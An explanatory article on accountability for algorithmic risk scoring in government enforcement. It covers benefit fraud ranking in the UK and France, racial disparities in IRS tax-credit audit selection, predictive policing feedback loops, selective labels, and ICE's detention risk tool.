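# Accountability for AI systems that rank people for government enforcement

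## How agencies rank people, and what accountability requires

Tax offices, benefit agencies, immigration services and police forces are responsible for far more people than their staff can check. Many now use a statistical or machine-learning model to choose which people or cases to check. The model gives each person or case a score, a number that expresses how likely some outcome is, such as an overpaid benefit or an understated income. Ranking means putting people in order of score so that staff deal with the highest first. It affects who receives an audit letter, a home visit or a demand for bank statements. Accountability for ranking concerns who has to answer for those choices, to whom, and with what consequences if the answer is poor.

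### From records to an enforcement decision

Ruth, an invented claimant, works changing shifts in a warehouse and receives a benefit that shrinks as her household's earnings rise. Her 20-year-old son lives with her. She regularly reports what each of them has earned, so the agency already holds the records the process needs: her declarations, payment history and household make-up.

The agency's analysts had earlier built a model from several thousand old cases that caseworkers had checked in full. For each case, a caseworker had recorded whether there was a serious overpayment. A serious overpayment is the target, the outcome the analysts want to predict. The caseworker's finding is the label, which stands for the target in the data. The label can differ from the target because caseworkers miss some overpayments and wrongly record others. The analysts then ran a fitting procedure to estimate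 how strongly each feature in the records is associated with the label.

Logistic regression, a common and fairly simple kind of model, multiplies the odds by a set amount for each feature. Suppose a claimant with no notable features has a 5% chance of a serious overpayment, or odds of 1 to 19. Variable earnings double the odds, an adult child at home multiplies them by 1.5, and a large monthly benefit doubles them again. Ruth has all three features, so her odds are 6 to 19 and her score is 6/25, or 24%. If the model is accurate, about three-quarters of claimants with records like hers have no serious overpayment, and the score doesn't show whether Ruth is one of them.

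The agency scores 1,000 claimants and ranks them. It has staff for 150 checks, so the 150th claimant's score becomes the threshold, the lowest score at which a case is checked. Ruth ranks 130th. If the agency had staff for only 100 checks, it would not have contacted her, even with the same records. Not all agencies follow the ranking strictly. According to Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026), French family-benefit inspectors work from a list in descending order of score but may depart from it, for instance to plan an efficient round of visits.

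Ruth has now been selected for investigation, but nobody has found anything against her. A caseworker asks for payslips and bank statements and compares them with her declarations. The investigation can end in her favour. In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether people receive the right amount of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that the problem in such a case may be an overpayment, an underpayment or fraud. Suppose that Ruth's caseworker finds that several months of her son's wages are missing from her declarations, and an official orders her to repay. That order is the enforcement decision, and it is the first step that changes her legal position. The letter gives the missing wages as the reason and does not include the 24%.

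Ranking people determines whose affairs an official examines, which is separate from deciding what a person owes, loses or keeps. Ruth's debt depends on the wages, whatever her score was. But a claimant with the same missing wages who came 400th on the list keeps the money solely because of the ranking. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's register of AI systems, makes the related point that public-sector algorithms often shift discretion instead of removing it. Here, the people who chose the target and set the number of checks now have most of the freedom that a caseworker once had in picking files.

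### Other ways of picking a case

Agencies have other ways to choose which cases to check. A fixed rule picks every case that meets a condition someone has set, such as every claim above a certain sum. Data matching compares the agency's records with another body's and picks the cases where they disagree. A tip-off from a neighbour, an employer or another office can also lead to a check, and some agencies check cases at random. In a fully automated decision, a computer goes beyond selecting cases and produces the enforcement decision itself, with no official involved.

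The DWP uses both matching and scoring. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, pieced together the department's methods from 51 freedom of information requests and the documents it released in response. They found agreements to match claims against land registry, student loan, earnings and other data. They also found at least five models for scoring claimants, four of which were still pilots at the time of the requests.

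A match is much easier for the person affected to contest than a score, because it comes with a specific allegation, such as that the tax authority has a record of wages the claimant did not declare. The claimant can reply that the wages belong to someone else. A tip-off usually contains something to deny too. A score contains no allegation, so if Ruth proved that her earnings vary and that her son lives at home, she would only confirm the inputs that put her on the list.

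One agency may use all these routes at once, and how large a role scoring plays depends on which checks are counted. According to Caf, 92% of the 31.5 million checks on family benefits in France in 2024 were automatic corrections based on data exchanged with other bodies, while the scoring model prompted 166,000, or under 1%. But the model prompted 46% of on-site inspections, which are the most intrusive checks an ordinary recipient is likely to face.

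Ranking is also well established outside benefits. The US Internal Revenue Service scores tax returns to find candidates for audit. Canada uses an algorithm to triage visa applications, the subject of *Is This Not Enough?* (2026). Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores reports of suspected child neglect to help staff decide which families to investigate. In policing, Chicago for some years scored residents by their risk of involvement in a shooting. The steps are broadly the same as in Ruth's case, but the stakes differ. An audit means some weeks of paperwork for a taxpayer, while a child protection investigation can end with the removal of a child.

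### How to measure a ranking

A ranking has to be judged on the whole list, and a few statistical terms describe how well it works. The table continues the invented example.

| | Serious overpayment | No serious overpayment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not selected | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all people who have a serious overpayment (100 of 1,000, or 10%). Precision is the share of selected people in whom staff find one (60 of 150, or 40%). Recall is the share of people with serious overpayments whom the agency selects (60 of 100, or 60%). The other 90 people selected had no serious overpayment and are false positives. The false positive rate is their share of everyone without a serious overpayment (90 of 900, or 10%).

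Although the false positive rate is 10%, 60% of the people selected had no serious overpayment. A reader who sees only the 10% could wrongly conclude that nine in ten selections were sound. Both percentages count the same 90 people, but the false positive rate is a share of all claimants without a serious overpayment, while the 60% is a share of the people who received a letter. An agency can quote either one truthfully, so a reader needs to know the denominator. The ranking is still far better than chance in this example, since 150 random checks would have found about 15 serious overpayments instead of 60.

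An agency that checks only the people it selects can fill in just the top row. It cannot see the 40 cases it missed, so it cannot calculate its recall, its false positive rate or even the base rate, and any claim that its ranking finds most of the fraud is a guess. To estimate these rates, it needs a random control sample, which is a set of cases picked by chance and checked in the same way as the others. The French family-benefits branch checks 6,000 random files a year. In the two years of samples used for its current model, 18% of files contained the kind of overpayment that the model targets.

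### What accountability means here

In politics, "accountability" can mean almost anything good. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 article on European governance, gave the word a narrower meaning that scholars of algorithms have since adopted. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or a whole agency, and a forum, such as a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

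Each element excludes something. A press release doesn't qualify because no particular forum receives it and nobody can ask questions about it. Consultation before a system starts doesn't qualify either, because accountability in this sense concerns past conduct. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, but not that they be imposed. He chose "consequences" over "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, many of whom cannot punish anyone but get results through publicity and parliaments. Transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because an agency can publish a great deal without anyone in particular having the job of examining it.

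Ranking fits this scheme badly, first because Ruth, who has the most reason to ask questions, does not know that a score put her on the list. The caseworker may not know either. In the UK, DWP uses a model to score requests for an advance on a first Universal Credit payment. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's published record of the tool, the employee who reviews a request receives no risk rating and is not told that the model referred it. There is a good reason to withhold this information, since an official who knows that a case is "high risk" may read the evidence accordingly. But it also means that the only official the claimant deals with cannot explain why the case came up.

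Agencies also tend to treat selection as an internal step that they need not account for separately. According to the DWP's record, claimants can appeal payment decisions in the usual way, with no separate process for the model. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic (a trait such as age, sex or disability that equality law covers). The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), contained none of those figures and stated that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation".

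The word "directly" matters a great deal here. The DWP's own record describes the advances model's output as the probability that an advance is fraudulent. In a freedom of information response that Currie and Spring collected, the department had said the model flags claims with a potentially high risk of "incorrectness", and denied that it flags them for fraud investigation. In those terms, the department can score a claimant for fraud, hold up the payment and ask for more evidence without having referred anyone for fraud investigation. The reply to Spencer may well be accurate, but it left a parliamentary forum without the numbers it needed to judge the ranking.

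There is a serious case for the agencies' view. Officials have always had to choose whom to check, and nobody could appeal against a tax inspector's hunch. A check that finds nothing does not change the person's entitlement. Disclosing details of a model may also help people evade it, which is the reason the DWP gives most often for refusing information. The department fully answered seven of the 51 requests that Currie and Spring studied.

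The comparison with a hunch is weaker than it looks, however, because an inspector's prejudice affects only that inspector's files, while a badly chosen weight in a model affects everyone the agency scores. Selection can also cause harm. Currie and Spring recount a Commons debate in January 2022 in which the MP Kate Osamor described 29 constituents, many of them single mothers from Bulgaria, whose benefits the DWP had suspended while its Risk Review Team looked at their claims. That team works from data matches and does not use the advances model, but a suspension harms a family just as much whichever method led to it. The fear of evasion is a reason to keep some details from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a regulator or an auditor who can examine them in confidence.

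Such forums matter even more because one person's file reveals so little. Ruth's papers could never show that the list had a precision of 40%, or that it affected one group more harshly than another. *Accountability Capture* (2025), which applies Bovens's model to algorithmic systems, stresses the role of record-keeping in giving an account. For a ranking, the useful records cover everyone scored and a sample of those left alone, and somebody has to demand them. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which oversees the rights of EU citizens in the UK, questioned the DWP about the advances model (IMA, 2026). After discussions that included a site visit, it reported that it was satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. This comes close to what Bovens had in mind, because a specific forum asked questions, received data and reached a judgment. But the judgment concerned only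 the groups whose rights the authority protects, and it rested partly on information that the public cannot inspect.

Such answers also go out of date. In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that algorithmic risk scoring was not used to choose cases for Targeted Case Reviews, as Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024) records. By November 2026 the DWP was testing an AI model to pick Universal Credit claims for review and said staff would make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

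### The legal standards

Courts and regulators need standards for judging a ranking. Five recur across the countries discussed here, though each legal system words them differently.

- **Lawful authority:** an agency needs a legal power to score people and to use their data for that purpose, and it may not hand to a computer a judgment that the law reserves for an official.
- **Equal treatment:** an agency may not treat people worse because of a protected characteristic, nor apply a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification.
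- **Reasons:** a person must receive enough explanation to understand and contest a decision, although in UK benefits law, as an article in Counsel magazine notes, the right to a written explanation belongs to decisions that carry a right of appeal.
- **A fair hearing:** a person must be able to learn the case against them and answer it before someone impartial.
- **Proportionality:** the intrusion must serve a legitimate aim and go no further than that aim warrants, which for a ranking includes the intrusion on everyone whose records the agency scores, even if it never selects them.

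## What the score is built to predict

Even when the aim is legitimate, such as protecting public money, someone has to decide what the score should predict to serve it. That choice largely determines who comes first on the list.

### Choosing the target

Suppose Ruth's agency has time to check one more person and must choose among Ruth, Owen and Sana. Ruth works changing shifts, Owen may have a partner he hasn't declared, and Sana is self-employed. The figures below are invented and represent the results of past checks on people like them.

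| | Chance of any overpayment | Chance of fraud | Average sum recovered | Staff hours | Sum recovered per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 50% | 2% | £300 | 2 | £150 |
| Owen | 20% | 15% | £900 | 10 | £90 |
| Sana | 30% | 5% | £2,000 | 25 | £80 |

Ruth ranks first if the target is any overpayment, Owen if it is fraud, and Sana if it is the sum recovered. Ruth ranks first again if the target is the most money per hour of staff time, because payslips are quick to read. Each target is a defensible way to protect public money, and there is no statistical way to decide which is right.

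The targets also differ in what they imply about the people selected. An overpayment can result from an honest mistake by the recipient or an error by the agency, whereas fraud requires intent. Caseworkers have to infer intent, so an agency that wants plentiful and consistent labels has a reason to predict overpayments rather than fraud, as the French family-benefits branch does. But a score that predicts overpayments ranks people with complicated lives higher, even if they are honest.

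The problem is harder for police forces because nobody has a full record of crime. If a force uses arrest as its target, the score estimates how likely officers are to arrest someone, which depends partly on where officers go.

Whether the target is a yes-or-no outcome or an amount also matters. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) describes the model at the centre of US tax-audit selection as historically a classifier, which predicts whether a taxpayer has misreported. With a yes-or-no target, a $200 error counts as much as a $20,000 one.

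Changing the target sometimes makes little difference. In *Tax Enforcement* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) plans its audits of tax credits. Planners can adjust the weights of four objectives: the money an audit brings in, the share of audits that change nothing, the time an audit takes, and the share of taxpayers who reply. Officials said that different weights tended to produce similar plans. But these plans set only how many returns of each type to audit, and a separate scoring system then picks most of the returns.

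### What past checks leave out

Once an agency has chosen what to predict, it needs labels, and it usually has them only for people it has already checked. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes this as the selective labels problem, in which past decisions hide the true outcome in some cases.

Say that 10% of an agency's 1,000 self-employed claimants have a serious overpayment. Caseworkers have checked only the 40 they received tip-offs about, and found a serious overpayment in 20. A model fitted to those 40 cases will estimate a 50% risk for self-employed claimants. The tip-offs explain the high rate, but the model's data don't include them, so the model assigns the same risk to every self-employed claimant. Some agencies do feed caseworkers' impressions into the model, as Rotterdam did with subjective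 notes. A model can just as easily underestimate risk, because if caseworkers have never checked a certain kind of claimant, the data contain no overpayments of that kind, however many there are.

Testing the model on old investigations won't expose either error, because the test cases have the same gaps. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of hospital patients, makes this point about any evaluation limited to cases with known outcomes. Child protection hotline staff face the same problem, since they learn what happened only in the families they decide to investigate. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated that situation and found that performance fell for every method except the one that predicted the staff's decisions.

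Analysts can try to correct the data by giving more weight to the kinds of people whom caseworkers rarely checked. This works only if the agency has checked at least some people of every kind and its records include whatever made caseworkers suspicious. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records include this information. An agency can avoid the problem by checking a random control sample.

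### When the label records enforcement

Even for people an agency has checked, the label may describe how the process ended more than what the person did. For example, most US audits of tax credits are done by post, and if the taxpayer doesn't reply, the IRS normally refuses the credit and records the audit as having led to a change. According to GAO, between 25% and 36% of audits from the main selection system ended with no response from the taxpayer each year from 2017 to 2022.

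Some of those taxpayers were probably entitled to the money. They may have moved, not understood the letter or lacked the documents the IRS requested. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers were more likely than others not to reply. Planners use past results to decide which kinds of returns to audit, so GAO warned that the agency could end up choosing taxpayers who are unlikely to reply over those whose returns are likely to contain errors.

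The officials said in partial answer that earlier research had not suggested that many non-respondents were eligible, and they estimated that the records overstated wrongdoing to a similar degree for Black and other taxpayers. If so, the labels overstate wrongdoing, but the overstatement adds little to the racial gap. The IRS nevertheless accepted GAO's recommendation to calculate its results without these default cases.

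### Feedback in policing

A mistaken label does more damage if it influences where officials look next. In a hypothetical example, areas A and B have equal crime, but past patrols concentrated on A, so the police start with 60 recorded crimes there and 40 in B. The force has ten patrols a week, and each records one crime wherever it goes. The table compares two ways to assign them: sending all ten to the area with more recorded crime, or dividing them in proportion to the records.

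| | All patrols to the top area: crimes recorded in A and B | A's share | Patrols in proportion: crimes recorded in A and B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 and 40 | 60% | 60 and 40 | 60% |
| Week 1 | 70 and 40 | 64% | 66 and 44 | 60% |
| Week 10 | 160 and 40 | 80% | 120 and 80 | 60% |
| Week 50 | 560 and 40 | 93% | 360 and 240 | 60% |

Under the first rule, A looks steadily worse although its crime has not changed. The second rule is milder, but it never corrects the initial error. Under either rule, the force could cite its growing records as proof that it had been right about A.

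Kristian Lum and William Isaac drew wide attention to this worry by simulating PredPol, a commercial tool for predicting crime locations, on police records from Oakland, California. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) recounts that the model marked predominantly Black neighbourhoods as hotspots, and that arrests there could then become training data for the next round. The simulation showed how the records could mislead the model, but it did not measure what happened when officers followed its predictions.

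Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017) built a mathematical model of this process in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* and proved why police can keep returning to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. They also found that crime reports from residents, which don't depend on patrols, weaken the loop without removing it. The same happens in the example above under the first rule. If residents of each area report five crimes a week, A's share after ten weeks is 70% instead of 80%, but it then climbs towards 75%.

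Their remedy changes the data that go into the model, not the model itself. In the example, the police could count crimes per patrol. Under the proportional rule, they would find one crime per patrol in both areas and see that the areas are equal. Under the first rule, they would have no patrols in B, so they would need to send some there regardless of the ranking. Those patrols would serve the same purpose as a random control sample.

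Later researchers placed policing within the wider selective labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists it alongside child welfare and financial auditing. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains that calculating a model's overall error from selective labels, or comparing its error rates between groups, requires added assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with decision-makers who know things that the data omit, as police officers usually do. In such cases, the data may only narrow these measures to a range. A force's arrest records alone therefore cannot show that its ranking is even-handed, or fully prove that it is not.

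### The US tax-audit study

The IRS is unusual in having a large set of random audits. For these research audits, it selects taxpayers at random from groups of the filing population and goes through their returns almost line by line. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used them to find out whether, and why, the agency audited Black taxpayers more often than others. The team, which included IRS and Treasury researchers, had about 148 million tax returns for 2014, the 780,627 ordinary audits of those returns, and 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014.

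Neither the agency nor the team knew taxpayers' race, so the team estimated it from names and addresses. The method starts from the Black share of the population and adjusts the odds for each clue:

*odds that a taxpayer is Black = population odds × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio*

Each ratio compares how common the clue is among Black people and among everyone else. If Black people make up 12% of the population, the starting odds are 12 to 88. Multiplying by ratios of 2, 3 and 4 raises the odds to 288 to 88, a probability of 77%. The method assumes that the clues are independent once race is known, which the team accepted is probably untrue. To see how much this mattered, they matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, in which people had stated their race, and found the estimates reasonably accurate.

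The team then calculated the audit gap in two ways. The first method counts the taxpayer above as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. It gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. This is probably too low, because splitting people this way mixes the two groups. The second method fits a straight line to the relationship between the probability of being Black and the audit rate, and takes the difference between the line's values at 0% and 100%. It gave a gap of 1.34 points, which is probably too high, because names and neighbourhoods are also related to income and other things that affect audits. The North Carolina records supported both expectations. The true gap therefore probably lies between the two figures, which means the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The team found similar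 gaps in four other years between 2010 and 2018.

Most of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers. The IRS audited 1.45% of claimants and 0.31% of other taxpayers. Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, which explained about a fifth of the gap in the main calculation. Another 70% to 73% came from unequal audit rates among claimants, where the IRS audited about 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. This split is less certain than the gap itself, because other reasonable calculations put the share from unequal audit rates among claimants between 32% and 83%.

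Deliberate discrimination is an unlikely explanation because selection for these audits was largely automatic and race was not an input. Differences in underreported tax did not explain the gap either. Among claimants with similar amounts of underreported tax, the IRS still audited Black claimants more often.

### What happened with a different target

To test whether the target was responsible, Elzayn and colleagues treated the randomly audited EITC returns as the whole population. They ranked these returns in different ways and each time selected the top 1.45%, the share the IRS actually audited. One target was the amount of tax credits a person had wrongly claimed, and the other was all underreported tax, whatever the cause. For each target, they ranked the returns once by the true amounts, which no agency could know in advance, and once by amounts predicted from information available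 before an audit.

| Basis of the ranking | Black claimants selected | Other claimants selected | Selected returns with any underreporting | Average underreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% | – | – |
| Credit errors, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | 89.1% | $5,952 |
| Credit errors, true amounts | 2.31% | 1.23% | 100% | $9,595 |
| All underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | 90.2% | $10,164 |
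| All underreported tax, true amounts | 0.74% | 1.63% | 100% | $22,578 |

The simulation came close to the real gap when the model predicted credit errors, but the gap reversed when it predicted all underreported tax. IRS rules prevented the team from disclosing details of the real selection process, but public documents describe the agency's main EITC audit programme as a search for people who don't qualify for credits. Those documents and the simulation results are good evidence that the choice of what to predict produced much of the real gap.

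The reason is that Black claimants and others tend to misreport in different ways. Large credit errors usually involve a child whom the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, and the random audits found such errors on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. This gap probably arises partly because an adult who lives with an unmarried partner generally cannot claim the partner's child, and Black Americans are less likely to be married. The largest sums of unpaid tax, by contrast, come from people, disproportionately not Black, who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit.

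Besides the choice of target, poor prediction seems to have added to the disparity. A ranking by true credit errors produced a gap of 1.08 percentage points, compared with 1.75 for a ranking by predicted errors and 1.96 in reality. One likely cause is that the birth records the IRS uses to check family relationships more often lack the father's details for children on Black taxpayers' returns. GAO also found that some risk scores in the selection system varied by sex, and that the IRS had not updated them since 2001.

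### Whether a better target reduces both error and disparity

Results like these make many researchers optimistic. If a ranking burdens one group because its target is a poor stand-in for what the agency wants, a better target should make the ranking both more accurate and fairer. In a well-known earlier case, a US health-care algorithm predicted spending instead of health, and researchers linked that choice to racial disparities.

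The tax study supports this view in part. Switching the prediction from credit errors to all underreported tax raised the average sum found by about 70%, and the heavier burden on Black claimants disappeared. But the share of selected people who had underreported anything rose only from 89.1% to 90.2%, so the switch spared few additional innocent people an audit. Non-Black claimants also became almost four times as likely as Black claimants to be audited. That gap is wider than the one in the ranking by true amounts, so real differences in unpaid tax can't explain all of it.

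Cost is the larger obstacle. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370 in staff time, against $23 for other EITC returns. Switching to the broader target would raise the share of selected returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93%. By a rough calculation from these averages, audits would find about $180 of underreporting per dollar of staff cost under the credit target and $29 under the broader one. The extra tax would still far exceed the extra cost, so an agency that could hire more examiners would gain by switching. But an agency with a fixed staff that wanted the most money per hour would have a reason to keep the credit target, just as Ruth's agency had a reason to check her before Sana.

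Elzayn and colleagues partly tested this by rerunning the simulation with the share of business returns held fixed. With the broader target, the new simulation selected more Black claimants than the first had, but the disparity was still smaller than with the credit target or in actual practice. So a better target can help even an agency that cannot expand its most expensive work. However, these are simulations, and they leave out some practical limits, such as which problems an examiner can resolve by post.

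### What the IRS changed

The IRS did not dispute the main result. In May 2023, then-commissioner Danny Werfel wrote to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency did not consider race in selection and was evaluating changes, including a target broader than EITC overclaims. That September, the IRS (2023) reported in a second letter that internal work had validated the study's general findings. It promised to conduct far fewer postal audits of tax credits, change how the risk score uses information about where children live, and pilot two new selection methods, with public results.

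A later report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), found that the division responsible for EITC audits started 86,521 of them in fiscal year 2024, down 53% from 183,607 the year before. The division had also largely replaced the old scoring model. One of the pilots still targeted eligibility for credits but tried a machine-learning model in place of the existing rules. The other, which began in August 2024, selected returns for business expenses, which was closer to what the study had proposed.

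Cutting the number of audits spares many people, but it does not by itself change who ranks highest. If the IRS halves its EITC audits and keeps the same ranking method, Black claimants may still be about three times as likely as others to be audited. In May 2025, the IRS had no results showing whether the new scoring had lowered that ratio. TIGTA also found that the IRS had set no goal for reducing the disparity, although the IRS regarded the earlier estimates as a baseline and agreed to monitor the demographics of those selected every year.

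The IRS shares responsibility for the old target with some of the bodies that now hold it to account for its ranking. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) notes that Congress, GAO and the inspector general had pushed for more EITC audits because they were concerned about overpayments. The subcommittee believed this pressure influenced how officials set the algorithms.

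Since then the agency has lost many of its examiners. New audits of individual returns fell by 30% in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025*. A smaller staff makes cheap postal audits more attractive, and Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All* predicts that the IRS will turn to easy targets such as tax credits. In September 2026, *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reported that audits still focused overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers, and that middle-income earners were the least likely to be audited.

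## Errors, thresholds and the cost of being wrongly selected

Even with a well-chosen target, an agency will select people who have done nothing wrong. If the outcome it is looking for is rare, they will usually make up most of the people it selects. How many there are depends on the model's accuracy, the number of staff and the threshold.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency handles 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 (2%) are fraudulent, and has enough staff to check 1,000. Its model finds fraud three times as often as random selection would, so 60 of the 1,000 selected claims are fraudulent (a precision of 6%) and 940 are not. The agency misses the other 1,940 fraudulent claims.

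A better model would help less than one might expect. If it found fraud ten times as often as random selection, 800 of the 1,000 selected claims would still be free of fraud. Even with a perfect model, staff would miss half the fraud, because they can check only 1,000 of the 2,000 fraudulent claims.

The agency could also change the number of checks. The middle columns of this table show what it would find if it worked further down the same ranking. The figures are invented, except those in the second and last rows.

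| Claims checked | Fraudulent | Not fraudulent | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25 | 225 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 940 | 6% | 3% |
| 5,000 | 225 | 4,775 | 4.5% | 11% |
| 20,000 | 640 | 19,360 | 3.2% | 32% |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% | 100% |

A lower threshold catches more fraud, but the additional checks are less likely to find it. Going from 1,000 checks to 5,000 finds another 165 fraudulent claims but also means investigating another 3,835 people who committed no fraud. An agency that lets its staffing set the threshold, as Ruth's did, makes this trade-off without discussing it. If it hires more caseworkers, it will investigate people on weaker grounds than before.

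The alternative is to ask whether each further check is worth its cost. Suppose that finding a fraudulent claim saves £3,000 and a check takes £100 of staff time. Going from 250 checks to 1,000 finds 35 more fraudulent claims, which saves £105,000 and costs £75,000, a net gain to the agency of £30,000. But those checks also affect 715 people who committed no fraud. If being investigated does each of them £50 of harm in lost wages, travel and worry, the total harm is £35,750, which is more than the agency gains. This calculation leaves out deterrence, which could make the extra checks worthwhile. Still, an agency that counts only its own costs will set the threshold too low.

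### Wrong predictions, wrong records and wrong inferences

People can be wrongly selected or wrongly penalised for different reasons, and a safeguard against one kind of error may not prevent another.

Most of the 940 are wrong predictions based on accurate records. People with such records do commit fraud more often than average, but these people haven't, and they have nothing in their records to correct. An investigator who is willing to conclude that there was no fraud can clear each of them, and a random control sample can show how common such cases are and whether the model is worth using.

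A wrong record is a false fact in the data, such as another worker's wages filed under the claimant's number. Tests of the model's overall accuracy are unlikely to reveal it, because a model can be accurate on average even when a few people's data are badly wrong. The person affected is often the only one who can spot the mistake, so the best safeguard is to show people their data and let them correct it.

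A wrong inference happens during the investigation. For example, a caseworker might see monthly transfers from a claimant's sister and treat them as undeclared income, when the sister is repaying a loan. The bank statement is accurate, and a better model would not have prevented the error. The error can be caught if the claimant can respond before the decision, receives a written reason that names the transfers, or appeals.

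A wrong prediction by itself leads only to a check, but a wrong record or inference can lead to a wrongful debt or penalty. Correction and appeal rights therefore matter even when the ranking is good.

### What a wrong selection costs

The mildest consequence of being wrongly selected is a delay and an evening spent looking for payslips. Suspending payments is much worse. If the agency in the example withheld payments for four weeks during each check, the 940 people without fraud would go a combined 3,760 weeks without payments, or about 63 weeks for every fraudulent claim found. A home visit brings an inspector into a family's home, and a police stop can lead to a search or the use of force.

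Detention is the most serious harm that wrongful selection can cause. In *Velesaca v. Wolf*, a 2020 lawsuit over immigration arrests in New York, the plaintiffs described people who spent weeks or months in local jails before a meaningful hearing and risked losing jobs, homes and children. Judge Alvin Hellerstein held that losing one's liberty is itself irreparable harm, and that a later hearing cannot undo the time already spent in detention. Poor conditions can add to the harm. *Judge rules ICE sought to 'inflict punishment' on immigrants held in NY* (Sundaram and Gonella, 2026) reports that another judge found that detainees in Manhattan holding cells had gone without sleep, adequate medical care and sufficient food and water. That ruling did not address how officials chose whom to detain.

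### The US immigration risk assessment

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people whom the US government wants to deport, and often has to decide whether to hold them while their cases proceed. Since 2012 its officers have used the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), which recommends whom to detain. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) reconstructs the tool's early versions from more than 1,700 pages of rules, training materials and memos.

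The RCA adds up points under fixed rules to produce two scores. One represents danger to the public and is based mainly on criminal history. The other represents the risk that the person will abscond, and is lower for people with ties to the community. Thresholds turn each score into a low, medium or high rating. For most people whom the law did not require ICE to detain, the first version recommended release only if both ratings were low. If either was high, it recommended detention with the option of bond, a sum paid to secure release. In all other cases, it left the decision to a supervisor.

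Daniel, a hypothetical person, has one pending assault charge, which gives him a danger score of 4. His flight score is −5 because he lives with his family (−1), has had the same address for a year (−1), has a child who is a US citizen (−2) and holds valid identification (−1). In 2013 both scores were just inside the low band, so the tool would have recommended release. If he had lost his identification, his flight score would have been −4, a medium risk, and a supervisor would have decided his case.

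In January 2014 ICE lowered the maximum score for "low danger" from 4 points to 3. This made Daniel a medium danger, though his record was the same, and ruled out a recommendation to release him. Evans and Koulish had asked for the evidence behind the points and the changes to them, but received no documents showing any. They conclude that ICE changed the tool partly so that supervisors would override it less often. If so, the thresholds followed existing detention habits, and "medium risk" did not correspond to any known probability that a person would flee or hurt someone.

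The RCA also shows how a wrong record or rule can affect a score. It counted charges that had been dropped, though not those that had been dismissed. An officer's judgment that someone belonged to a gang added 7 points, enough on its own for a medium danger rating. The RCA also wrongly classified some people with removal charges related to domestic violence as subject to mandatory detention. As a result, they were told in their paperwork that they could not ask an immigration judge to review their detention, although that review was the safeguard most likely to catch the error.

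ICE cannot easily count its false positives either, because once it detains someone, nobody can observe whether they would have turned up for court if released. The nearest check is judges' later bond decisions. The *Velesaca* plaintiffs said that about 40% of detainees who got a substantive bond hearing won release on bond. That figure is a rough guide at best, since a judge may have more evidence than the arresting officer did.

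### Removing the release recommendation

On 5 June 2017 ICE changed the software so that it could no longer recommend release for anyone. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* reported that the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, confirmed the change and said it brought the tool into line with a presidential order on immigration enforcement. The tool had already lost the option to recommend bond in 2015, according to The Intercept (2020), which used data obtained by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU). The tool could now only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor, so it could not recommend Daniel's release however low his scores were.

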